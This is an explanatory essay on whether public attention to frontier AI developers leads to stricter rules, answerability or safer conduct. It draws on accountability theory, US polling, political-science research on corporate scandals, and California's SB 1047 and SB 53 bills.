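# How public attention to AI developers affects the governance and accountability of frontier AI

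## What it means for an AI developer to be visible, scrutinised and accountable

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks in many fields. The clearest examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models most people encounter through the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governance here means everything that steers what such a company does, including laws, regulators, courts, investors and the company's own policies. Few people outside the technology industry followed these companies or their governance until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Voters, journalists and legislators now do, but they disagree about what their attention achieves. Some expect it to force regulation and better behaviour, while others suspect that companies skilled at publicity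 will use it to their own advantage.

Which companies count depends on the definition. Meta and xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk, also train large general models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Legislators tend to define the term by how much computing power a company uses for training. It excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model and chipmakers such as Nvidia, though people ordinarily call them all "AI companies". This loose usage matters when reading polls, because pollsters usually ask about AI companies or businesses in general and seldom about the few at the frontier. Most of the polls are also American.

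"Attention" is also a loose word, covering at least three things. Visibility is how widely people know and talk about a company or its leaders, whether in praise or blame. Scrutiny is deliberate examination by people looking for faults, such as a reporter with leaked memos, a legislator's staff drafting questions, or an evaluator testing a model for dangerous abilities. A flattering magazine profile raises visibility with hardly any scrutiny, and an evaluator can work for months without the public noticing. Salience, which applies more to issues than to companies, is the importance people give an issue, especially when they vote. Someone may recognise Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and distrust his company, but still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

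### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is harder to define, because in political speech the word is mostly used as praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning: a relation between an actor and a forum to which the actor has to answer. The forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

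The relation between actor and forum has three stages. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and, where something has gone wrong, explains and justifies it. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate or whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that a forum need not punish anyone, but that without the possibility of consequences the actor is only supplying information. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

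Accountability in this sense differs from transparency, participation and answerability. Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a company. It helps a forum do its work but does not ensure that a forum will examine what the company has published. Participation means consulting the public before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Answerability is one part of accountability, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word for the stage at which an actor has to give reasons for its conduct, before any debate or penalty. In another paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. This section is about the mechanism, since a company can be conscientious without being accountable to anyone, or behave badly under close supervision.

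Bovens had European officials in mind, who exercise public authority, so extending the idea to companies that sell software needs an argument. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that frontier developers set rules with public effects when they write the guardrails and "constitutions" that shape what their models will and will not do for users around the world, and that no political community authorised them to do so. Abiri doubts that companies can fix this alone. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that Meta created to review its decisions on users' posts, may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it does not justify Meta's holding that power. Customers and competitors can discipline a company for faults that customers see, but they are a weak check on risks that fall on people who never bought the product.

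Three cases show how far fame, supervision and openness can come apart.

OpenAI became famous within weeks of releasing ChatGPT. People could sue over harm afterwards, but no American law required the company to explain to an outside body why it had judged the system fit for release.

The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation clears and settles most trades in American shares, but few owners of those shares have heard of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, examines its clearing subsidiaries and can block changes to their rules.

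In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would adopt as its models grew more dangerous. Anyone could read the policy, but Anthropic did not have to answer to an outside body for following it. The company had written the thresholds, would judge for itself whether its models had crossed them, and could amend the text, and no regulator was responsible for penalising a breach. Legislators have since written parts of this practice into law.

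OpenAI could move closer to the clearing house's position only if a forum took an interest in it, however famous it was. One of the first to do so was Italy's data-protection authority, which in March 2023 ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

Bovens's definition is difficult to use here because it counts informal consequences, including bad publicity. In his example, allegations of nepotism ruined the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner. If bad press is itself a consequence, then attention produces accountability by definition and there is nothing left to investigate. The solution is to treat publicity as a possible cause and look for effects beyond it, such as a fine, a lost contract, a blocked release, a dismissed executive or a reversed decision.

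### How attention has grown, and how to measure it

The best-known marker of the companies' fame is the TIME cover of December 2025, when the magazine named the "Architects of AI" its person of the year. The editors have awarded the title each year since 1927 to whoever, in their view, did most to shape the headlines. One version of the cover imitated the photograph *Lunch Atop a Skyscraper*, with eight technology leaders on a steel beam (Catalini, 2025, *'Architects of AI' named Time magazine's 2025 person of the year*). Five of them run companies that train large general models: Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell chips, and Fei-Fei Li is a pioneer of the field with a start-up, World Labs. The editors deliberately chose people rather than the technology, although they had given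 the 1982 title to the personal computer.

The TIME cover is decent evidence of AI developers' visibility by the end of 2025, but weak evidence of how much scrutiny they faced. It records the judgement of a few editors, who were not complete outsiders. OpenAI had signed a multiyear licensing deal with the magazine in 2024, as Axios noted in *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025). TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, co-founded the software company Salesforce and is enthusiastic about AI, though he says he keeps out of editorial decisions. The choice was not simple praise, since the editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, warned in the same issue of "an extraordinary concentration of power among a handful of business leaders".

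Researchers who want a finer measure usually count the articles that name a company each month in a fixed set of outlets. The method takes little effort and gives a long series, but the raw totals can mislead. Republished wire stories inflate them. The broadcaster PBS republished Catalini's Associated Press report on the TIME cover, for example, so a careless count would record one reporter's story twice. Searches for product names can also return unrelated articles, since Claude is a first name and Gemini a star sign. A count gives a product launch the same weight as an investigation, unless someone reads the articles and codes them for tone and subject. It also measures what outlets publish, which may differ from what people take in.

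Surveys measure the audience more directly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, found in February that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023, though Pew has since changed the wording of the question. It also found that 24% used Gemini, 8% used xAI's chatbot Grok, and 6% used Claude. Use is only a rough gauge of visibility, but it suggests that the general public barely knew Anthropic's product two months after the company's chief executive appeared on the cover of TIME. Editors, investors and legislators can give a developer far more attention than the public does. Which audience matters depends on how attention is supposed to work, since millions of people must care about an issue for it to affect an election, but a committee chair's interest can be enough for a congressional hearing.

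### What Americans think of AI and its makers

Concern about AI is widespread, but it has not risen steadily. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% of respondents think AI does more harm than good, compared with 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70%. So greater familiarity does not reliably bring hostility, at least not year by year. The sharpest recent rise in concern was among adults under 30, 47% of whom now see more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

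Gottfried and colleagues found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. Between the two polls there was a good deal of alarming news, and leaders of frontier developers themselves called for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure" and AP-NORC's published answers leave almost no room for such a group. Still, they give no hint of a great shift in opinion over those months, which suggests that most people who were going to worry about the speed of AI were already worried.

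Trust in the companies is low and has split along party lines. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share was the same in 2024, but Democrats' distrust had since risen from 59% to 65% while Republicans' had fallen from 60% to 53%. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI changed more, rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats and falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The change of president in January 2025 probably explains much of that shift.

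Other polls find that people are suspicious of AI companies' motives but also give them some credit. In May, 78% of respondents told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 71% that they were trying to advance science and medicine. When Gallup (2026) asked in June about confidence in institutions, 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 17% for newspapers and 9% for Congress. These results weaken the hope that public distrust will lead to accountability, because people have even less confidence in some of the forums that would have to question the companies.

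Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found almost all the distrust of the industry in rich English-speaking countries, with trust stable or rising in most others. Yet the European Union, which is mostly outside the English-speaking world, adopted a broad AI law in 2024, so popular distrust can hardly be necessary for strict rules.

### Agreeing with regulation and voting on it

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 48% wanted much more regulation and another 27% somewhat more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called federal action extremely or very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent,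 rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

These answers were easy to give, though, because saying yes required no trade-off and the pollsters had raised the subject. Support shrinks as the question forces people to choose. In an October AP-NORC poll, also reported in EconoTimes, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Respondents could name as many issues as they liked, so the 35% overstates how many would put AI first.

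AI ranks even lower when people have to name an issue unprompted. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Economic issues drew 29% of answers, while fewer than 4% named AI, too few for it to appear in Pew's published results. In October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters to name the most important problem facing the country. AI did not have its own category in the results, and 2% of answers were classed as "other". A few weeks later, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) again found the economy, health care and Iran at the top.

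So a politician can conclude that the public demands regulation or that it barely thinks about it. Congressional staff leaned towards the latter view. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior aides, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters. The survey preceded the alarms of the summer, but what legislators believe about voters' concern may matter as much as the concern itself.

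Two things make it harder to tell what voters want on AI. First, many voters side with neither party. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, a larger share than for any other subject on their list, and Labow reports that 39% trusted neither to handle it well. A voter who cares a great deal about AI may therefore not know which party to support. Second, concern about AI can be concern about local data centres. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, and in the Quinnipiac poll 72% opposed having an AI data centre in their own community. Anger over electricity bills and land puts real pressure on the industry, but not obviously to test models for dangerous abilities.

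### The question in testable form

Many commentators assume that public attention leads to regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicts that as abuses accumulate, the press will document them, the public will demand action, and policymakers will respond with oversight, as they typically did with earlier technologies. When it appeared in May 2025, Congress was moving in the other direction, considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws. Any step in the predicted sequence could also fail. People may read about abuses and not care much, or care but have no party to vote for. Legislators may hold hearings without passing a statute, or pass one so weak that the companies welcome it.

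Testing the claim means assessing stricter rules, greater answerability and safer conduct separately. Rules are stricter when companies must do what was previously optional and face a penalty if they don't. Bills that never pass do not count. Answerability has grown when an identifiable forum can demand information and reasons from a developer and does so. Conduct is safer when a company tests more thoroughly, delays or withholds a risky model, or has fewer serious incidents, whatever it promises in public. One of these can improve while another gets worse. For instance, a company that has to report more might look less hard for problems.

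The effect of attention is hard to isolate because attention to frontier developers rose at the same time as the power of their models, and legislators might have acted on that power alone. Causation can also run the other way, since new laws make news. Researchers can get some evidence by comparing well-known developers with obscure ones, the months before a scandal with the months after it, countries where AI dominates the news with countries where it does not, and AI with older industries that went through similar attention. None of these comparisons is a clean experiment, but together they make it possible to test whether more attention to frontier developers brings stricter rules, more answerability or safer conduct.

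## Whether public attention weakens business influence over the rules

The most developed argument that attention leads to stricter rules is in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), a book by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee. They accept that large companies usually get the regulation they want, because companies are organised and the public is not, but argue that a corporate scandal can temporarily change this. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), Lee explains that a scandal gives a large public the same facts at the same moment and reduces a complicated subject to a simple story of wrongdoing, which angers people who normally ignore politics. Politicians know roughly what pollsters and pressure groups will tell them, but they worry about this wider public because they cannot predict what it will do.

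For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

1. News of corporate wrongdoing makes people want stricter rules and care more about getting them.
2. Business has less influence over rules that the public cares about.
3. Somebody has a reform ready when the public starts to care, and somewhere to take it.
4. Attention lasts until the reform becomes law, and the law survives when attention fades.

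Researchers can test how news affects readers in experiments because they can control what people read. They can't randomly expose legislatures to scandals, so the evidence for later effects, including those on legislation, consists of case histories and correlations.

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's definition, which has dominated the field, was written with disasters in mind. It requires that the harm fall on a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn of it at the same time. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops both conditions, because the victims of corporate misconduct may be scattered and insiders often know about it long before anyone else. This looser definition suits AI better, since a developer's staff will normally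 learn of a dangerous failure before the public does.

### Whether news of wrongdoing changes opinion

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler tested how one scandal affected voters. In 2018 *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained, through an app, data on as many as 87 million Facebook users that it could use to target them with political advertising. Five years later, the researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about technology companies, and invited them back after ten days. A randomly chosen group then read a realistic news article about the scandal, while the rest read a neutral one about a retailer such as Office Depot or Carrefour. In all, 3,986 people completed both surveys.

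People who read about the scandal were more in favour of regulating technology companies in all four countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.32 in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The researchers had originally expected no effect in the United States, the companies' home country. The scale combined four statements, two of which mentioned a drawback of regulation, such as fewer inventions like the iPhone, so agreeing was a little harder than in most polls about AI.

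The article had a larger effect on salience. Asked how important the regulation of technology companies was to them personally, readers of the scandal article scored 0.44 higher on a five-point scale, or 0.55 higher in France and the United States. This result is probably more relevant to AI, because most Americans already want more regulation of it. A scandal would therefore have few people left to persuade, but it could do much more to increase the number who consider AI when deciding how to vote.

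Left-wing and right-wing readers reacted in much the same way. In the scandal group, strong support for regulation rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% among progressives. These before-and-after figures don't subtract any change in a control group, so they may overstate the article's effect.

Culpepper and colleagues estimate that anger accounted for more than 99% of the article's effect, though their published coefficients suggest a smaller share for salience. Reading the article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger was associated with a rise of 0.19 in salience, which comes to about 0.31 of the total 0.44. The researchers randomised who read the article but not how angry readers became, so some of its content, such as the fact that Facebook had escaped legal liability, may have changed people's minds without angering them. They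 have stronger evidence that scandals also affect people who don't already dislike the companies. Readers with little prior anger at technology firms moved by 0.32, compared with only 0.13 for those with a lot.

It is less clear that anger leads to action. Readers in Germany and the United States became more willing to sign a petition, contact a representative or join a protest about technology companies, but the change in France and Britain was not statistically significant. The readers who came to see the issue as more important had previously been the least inclined to take part, and they trusted the government less than other readers did. Culpepper and colleagues take this as a sign that scandals can engage people who have given up on politics. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who give unusually low answers in one survey tend to give higher ones in the next, whatever they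 have read in between.

Experiments on banks found smaller effects. For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in early 2020, and about 17,500 of them took part in the first experiment. Some read an article about a non-financial company, while others read one of five versions of an article about a real scandal at a bank such as Wells Fargo or Deutsche Bank. One version gave only the basic facts. The others added a left-wing party's reaction, a right-wing party's reaction, a victim's story, or an account of the bank's cosy relations with its regulators. All five raised support for stricter regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and including the victim's story did not increase the effect. A flattering article about the same bank had no significant effect, so the wrongdoing seems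 to have mattered more than the mention of a bank.

The results also varied by country. The scandal articles had a clear effect in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or Britain. Later in 2020, the researchers repeated the test with a different bank in each country, and the average effect fell to 0.06. This time the effect was clear in Australia, France and Britain, but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. Culpepper and colleagues think the Swiss trust their banks too much for a scandal to have the usual effect. They attribute the American result partly to that autumn's heated presidential campaign. If they are right, the timing of a scandal at an AI developer could matter as much as what the company did.

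A scandal also shifts opinion less where people have already taken sides. Culpepper told Grossmann about another experiment, in which people read that Exxon's own scientists had accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s while the company emphasized the uncertainty of the science in its lobbying. British, French and German readers and American Democrats then wanted more climate regulation, but American Republicans' views did not change. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, right-wing outlets blamed the morals of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, while left-wing outlets blamed weak regulation, and their audiences split the same way. AI is still closer to privacy than to climate change, since neither party has won over most Americans on it. AI scandals could have less effect if the parties adopt opposing positions or voters come to associate the companies with one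 side.

None of these experiments can show that a scandal changes a law. Participants received an article to read, whereas most people can skip a story about data protection. They answered questions soon after reading it, before the company had replied or other news had intervened, and reported only what they wanted or intended to do. Experiments on voters also don't test whether legislators will notice public opinion, believe that it will affect votes, agree on a text and overcome opposition, all of which must happen for opinion to become law.

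### Why companies do better when few people are watching

In an earlier comparison of takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Culpepper (2010) studied how companies win when there is no scandal. He concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He calls rule-making that the public does not follow "quiet politics".

Suppose a ministry has to write a technical rule that few voters have heard of. Its officials need advice from people who understand the industry, most of whom work in it. The ministry may hand the question to an expert committee that includes several company managers or appointees. Politicians have no electoral reason to master the subject, so they defer to the committee. Companies can pay staff to follow the matter for years, while the people the rule will affect are busy with other things. None of this requires bribery or even much pressure. Morgan and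 Ibsen (2021) point out in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* that the arrangement suits both sides, because governments want a healthy industry and need to know what it requires.

Once voters care about a rule, politicians have reason to learn the subject and to avoid looking like friends of the industry. Companies then have to find allies and win over the public. Their expertise gives them less influence because people may see it as self-interest. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that the news media are central to this change, because voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. He adds that this works only if people get the same news, which has become less common.

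Frontier AI is well suited to quiet politics because very few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model, and governments rely on the developers for much of what they know about the models' abilities. If Culpepper is right, public attention should matter more here than in an industry that officials already understand.

The best statistical support for his claim comes from *American Business and Political Power*, the political scientist Mark Smith's study of American lawmaking since the Second World War. Smith looked at more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. According to American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The explanation is that issues important enough to unite all of business usually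 matter to voters too. The finding is less reassuring about single industries. A few AI developers that want a reporting requirement softened do not need a united business lobby, and they may meet no opposition because nobody else has noticed.

Other research suggests that the public has much less influence. Martin Gilens compared Americans' opinions on 1,779 proposals with what the government did over the following four years. According to American Affairs, he found that average citizens' preferences had little or no effect, while affluent citizens' preferences had a considerable effect. Culpepper's theory would explain why average citizens lost on proposals the public ignored. But pollsters seldom ask about wholly obscure subjects, so average citizens must have lost on some fairly prominent proposals too.

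Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relation between lobbying money and policy change on nearly 100 randomly chosen issues, partly because American politics strongly favours existing rules. This is little comfort to people who want a new industry regulated, because a company that prefers to stay unregulated gets what it wants if lawmakers do nothing.

Businesses can have influence without lobbying when the economy depends on them. Political scientists call this structural power. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments drew up plans to rescue the banks, often against the wishes of individual banks, because a collapse would have brought down the rest of the economy. Intense public anger at the banks did not remove this power. AI developers would gain the same protection if hospitals, ministries and other businesses came to depend on their models.

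Companies can also win when the public is paying attention. Morgan and Ibsen describe both defeats and victories for business in Switzerland. When the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, Swiss voters learned how well managers were paid even when they failed. Campaigners eventually forced a referendum on executive pay, which passed in 2013 with 67.9% of the vote despite opposition from business. But Swiss companies defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country. In Germany, banks wanted looser rules on how much capital they had to hold. They chose to bring this normally specialist subject to the public, persuaded other businesses and trade unions that strict rules would cut off credit to small firms, and got the rules loosened. Companies seem to do well under scrutiny when they can convince a large group that it shares their interest.

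Attention can also divide companies. After the financial crisis, the British government made clear that it would impose structural reforms on the largest banks. The banks then stopped defending their common interests, and each sought terms that suited its own business. Frontier developers also have different business models, so if a government were determined to regulate them, some might help write rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

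Public attention to an issue can change faster than polls suggest. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults named Europe among their three main concerns for the next election. Two years later the country voted to leave the European Union, which most large companies had opposed. Much of the change in attention came from a party's promise to hold a referendum. AI's low rank among American voters' concerns is therefore a poor guide to where it would rank if a party campaigned on it.

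Even when a subject gets public attention, the public may overlook the clauses that determine what a law does. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government campaigned as a nationalist movement while continuing to make quiet deals with foreign manufacturers. Similarly, a legislature could pass a well-publicized AI law but work with a few company experts to set the amount of computing power at which the law applies to a model.

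### Why a reform has to be ready

Because angry voters do not draft bills, Culpepper and Lee give much of the credit for reform to policy entrepreneurs, people with a worked-out proposal who use a moment of public attention to get it adopted. Some hold office and others are outsiders, but Culpepper told Grossmann that they share tenacity, because most of them lose for years before an opportunity comes.

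The American food laws of 1906 are a classic example. According to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*, members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 bills to regulate food and drugs since 1879. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, had led a long campaign for a law, and journalists had exposed dangerous products. Then Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's filthy meat-packing plants. Within months, President Theodore Roosevelt signed two laws. According to the TR Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act*, one required federal inspection of all meat sold across state lines and set sanitary standards for the plants. The other banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs, and made producers list on the label eleven dangerous ingredients, including heroin and cocaine.

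Culpepper told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, that scandals are like earthquakes, which release pressure that has built up over a long time. That fits the food and drug law of 1906 better than the popular story that Upton Sinclair's novel created a regulator. The historian James Harvey Young stresses that many forces lay behind the law, and Young (1981) calls Roosevelt a latecomer to the cause. Sinclair had mainly hoped to win sympathy for the workers in the plants, but Congress passed food laws, for which the bills and the campaign already existed.

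Cambridge Analytica allows a closer comparison, because the same scandal reached several legislatures at once.

The European Union already had a strict privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, shaped partly by an earlier scandal. Lobbyists had been weakening the draft in the European Parliament when Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how closely technology companies worked with American and British intelligence agencies. Culpepper argues that the outcry turned a law full of loopholes into the toughest of its kind. After Cambridge Analytica, the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, used the renewed anger to push for two more laws, the Digital Markets Act on competition and the Digital Services Act on online safety. The EU adopted them only in 2022, when people had many other complaints about the companies, so it is hard to say how much Cambridge Analytica contributed.

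The link is clearer in California. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already trying to put a privacy law to a public vote. After the scandal, state legislators expected him to win, so in 2018 they passed their own law, which would be easier for them to amend. Companies soon began to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart went back to the voters with a stricter version that legislators may strengthen but not weaken, and about 56% approved it.

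Congress passed no general privacy law. Members of both parties attacked Mark Zuckerberg at hearings in April 2018, but many did not understand his business. Culpepper cites a senator who asked how Facebook made money if it charged users nothing. The lack of a bill with committed supporters probably mattered more than this confusion. The Obama administration had drafted a bill after the Snowden revelations, but it consulted the companies so closely that privacy advocates disowned the bill, and the companies did not want a law anyway. An outsider like Mactaggart could not bypass Congress either, because the United States has no national referendum.

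Public opinion does not explain these differences. In the experiment, the Cambridge Analytica article shifted opinion more in the United States than in Britain, and about as much as in France and Germany, yet Congress did less than either the EU or California.

Congress can act quickly when a bill is already before it. In 2002 the Republican majority in the House of Representatives opposed new rules on corporate governance, but the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom forced them through within weeks as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. In 2010 Republican senators were blocking Dodd–Frank, a bill to regulate banks after the financial crisis. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee could subpoena documents, had his staff read through a mass of Goldman Sachs's emails. They found bankers using crude language about bad investments that the bank was selling to its own clients. Levin read the emails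 aloud to the bank's executives at a hearing, and the Republicans gave way within days. Culpepper says they disliked the bill as much as before but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

The financial crisis was nearly two years old and public anger had begun to fade, so Levin used his legal powers to find something that would revive it. A committee with similar powers could stir up public anger at an AI developer in the same way if the company's records contained anything as damaging.

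These are mostly famous cases, and scandals that changed nothing are easy to forget. Culpepper and Lee also study several failures, including FTX and Exxon, but Lee conceded to Grossmann that the average effect across all scandals might be small and might not even favour reform. He and Culpepper set out to show what a scandal makes possible rather than what usually follows one.

### What remains when attention fades

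In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to domestic problems tends to rise and fall in a regular order, which he called the issue-attention cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) sets out its five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, conditions may be at their worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are euphorically confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third, people realise what a solution would require, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the status quo. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people lose heart, others get bored and a newer issue comes along. In the last, the post-problem stage, the issue receives little attention apart from occasional revivals.

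The cycle gives developers a reason to delay a bill, because the public will be less determined once it has moved from alarm to counting the costs. Downs was thinking of pollution, though, and AI may not follow the same course. Developers release new models every few months, and any of them could cause new alarm, so attention might peak several times.

How long public attention has to last depends on how much work remains on the law. The Goldman Sachs hearing had to hold senators' interest for only a few days, because Dodd–Frank was already written. The food laws took months, but campaigners had spent decades preparing them. The EU took about four years after Cambridge Analytica to propose and adopt its two digital laws, and few scandals stay in the news that long. By then officials were working to the EU's own timetable, and news coverage mattered less.

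Downs relied on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in official records. They counted all 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 on which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. By that stage, a new agency has a budget, and its professional staff and the groups that depend on its work will resist its abolition.

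However, an active agency can still be lenient, because a government can reorganise a regulator to weaken it, as happened to Wiley. In 1907 the agriculture secretary created a board to set enforcement policy, and a second board followed in 1908 to advise on food additives. The two boards reduced Wiley's authority, and he resigned in 1912. In 1911 the Supreme Court had ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law, but officials now had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, and they lost several cases against notorious products. The bureau nevertheless survived and eventually became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA, seizures of adulterated and mislabelled drugs increased in the 1920s and 1930s.

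Dodd–Frank has also lasted, but in a weaker form. In 2018, the government exempted more banks from some of the law's requirements. One of them was Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Culpepper expects this pattern, and told Gultasli that scandals are "temporary punctuations" in a politics that business normally dominates.

Mactaggart's ban on weakening amendments was meant to protect a law from that kind of erosion. The ban held in California, so the companies turned to other states. By Culpepper's account, Amazon wrote a milder privacy bill and gave it to a Virginia legislator, who got it passed. About 20 states now have privacy laws, and California's is still by far the strongest.

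## Laws on frontier developers since public attention grew

If Culpepper and Lee are right, companies should lose more often in legal fights that the public follows than in those it ignores. Since 2024, California, New York, the European Union and the US government have all made decisions about frontier AI, at very different levels of public interest. Any ranking of these decisions by attention is a rough judgement, because there is no common count of their news coverage. A law can also have other causes. An incident may frighten officials, the models may have become more capable, a party may see an advantage, or the companies may agree to rules that burden them little.

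| Measure | Duties for frontier developers | Public attention | Outcome | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, yearly audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | High for a state bill | Governor's veto, 2024 | Companies' warnings that they might leave |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Lower | In force since January 2026 | Companies' consent |
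| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Lower | Starts in January 2027 | California's example |
| Federal preemption (overriding state laws) | None; it would remove state duties | Low, then high | Congress declined twice in 2025; an executive order followed | States defending their powers |
| EU AI Act | Documentation for all general models, risk testing for the largest | High after ChatGPT | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | A law already in progress |
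| US checks, summer 2026 | Government review before wide release | Low until officials acted | Weeks of restrictions, then a voluntary framework | Fear of cyberattacks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors, board committees | Very high | Voluntary | Companies' consent |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Some outside testing, incident alerts | High | Declaration without deadlines | Signatories' consent |

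### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, which was probably more than any existing model had taken. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. It would also have required a yearly outside audit and let the state's attorney general sue developers.

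SB 1047 drew unusual attention for a technical state bill. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large technology investors opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic obtained amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that it held large models to the same standards whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

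The veto is some evidence against the view that publicity alone defeats companies. But most of the people who followed SB 1047 worked in technology, wrote about it or already had strong views on it, and Newsom had little reason to fear that ordinary voters would punish him. He had more reason to worry about the state's economy. OpenAI had warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, much as Swiss companies had warned that an inheritance tax would drive investment abroad.

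Newsom then asked a group of academics to propose a better approach. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose how they handle risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

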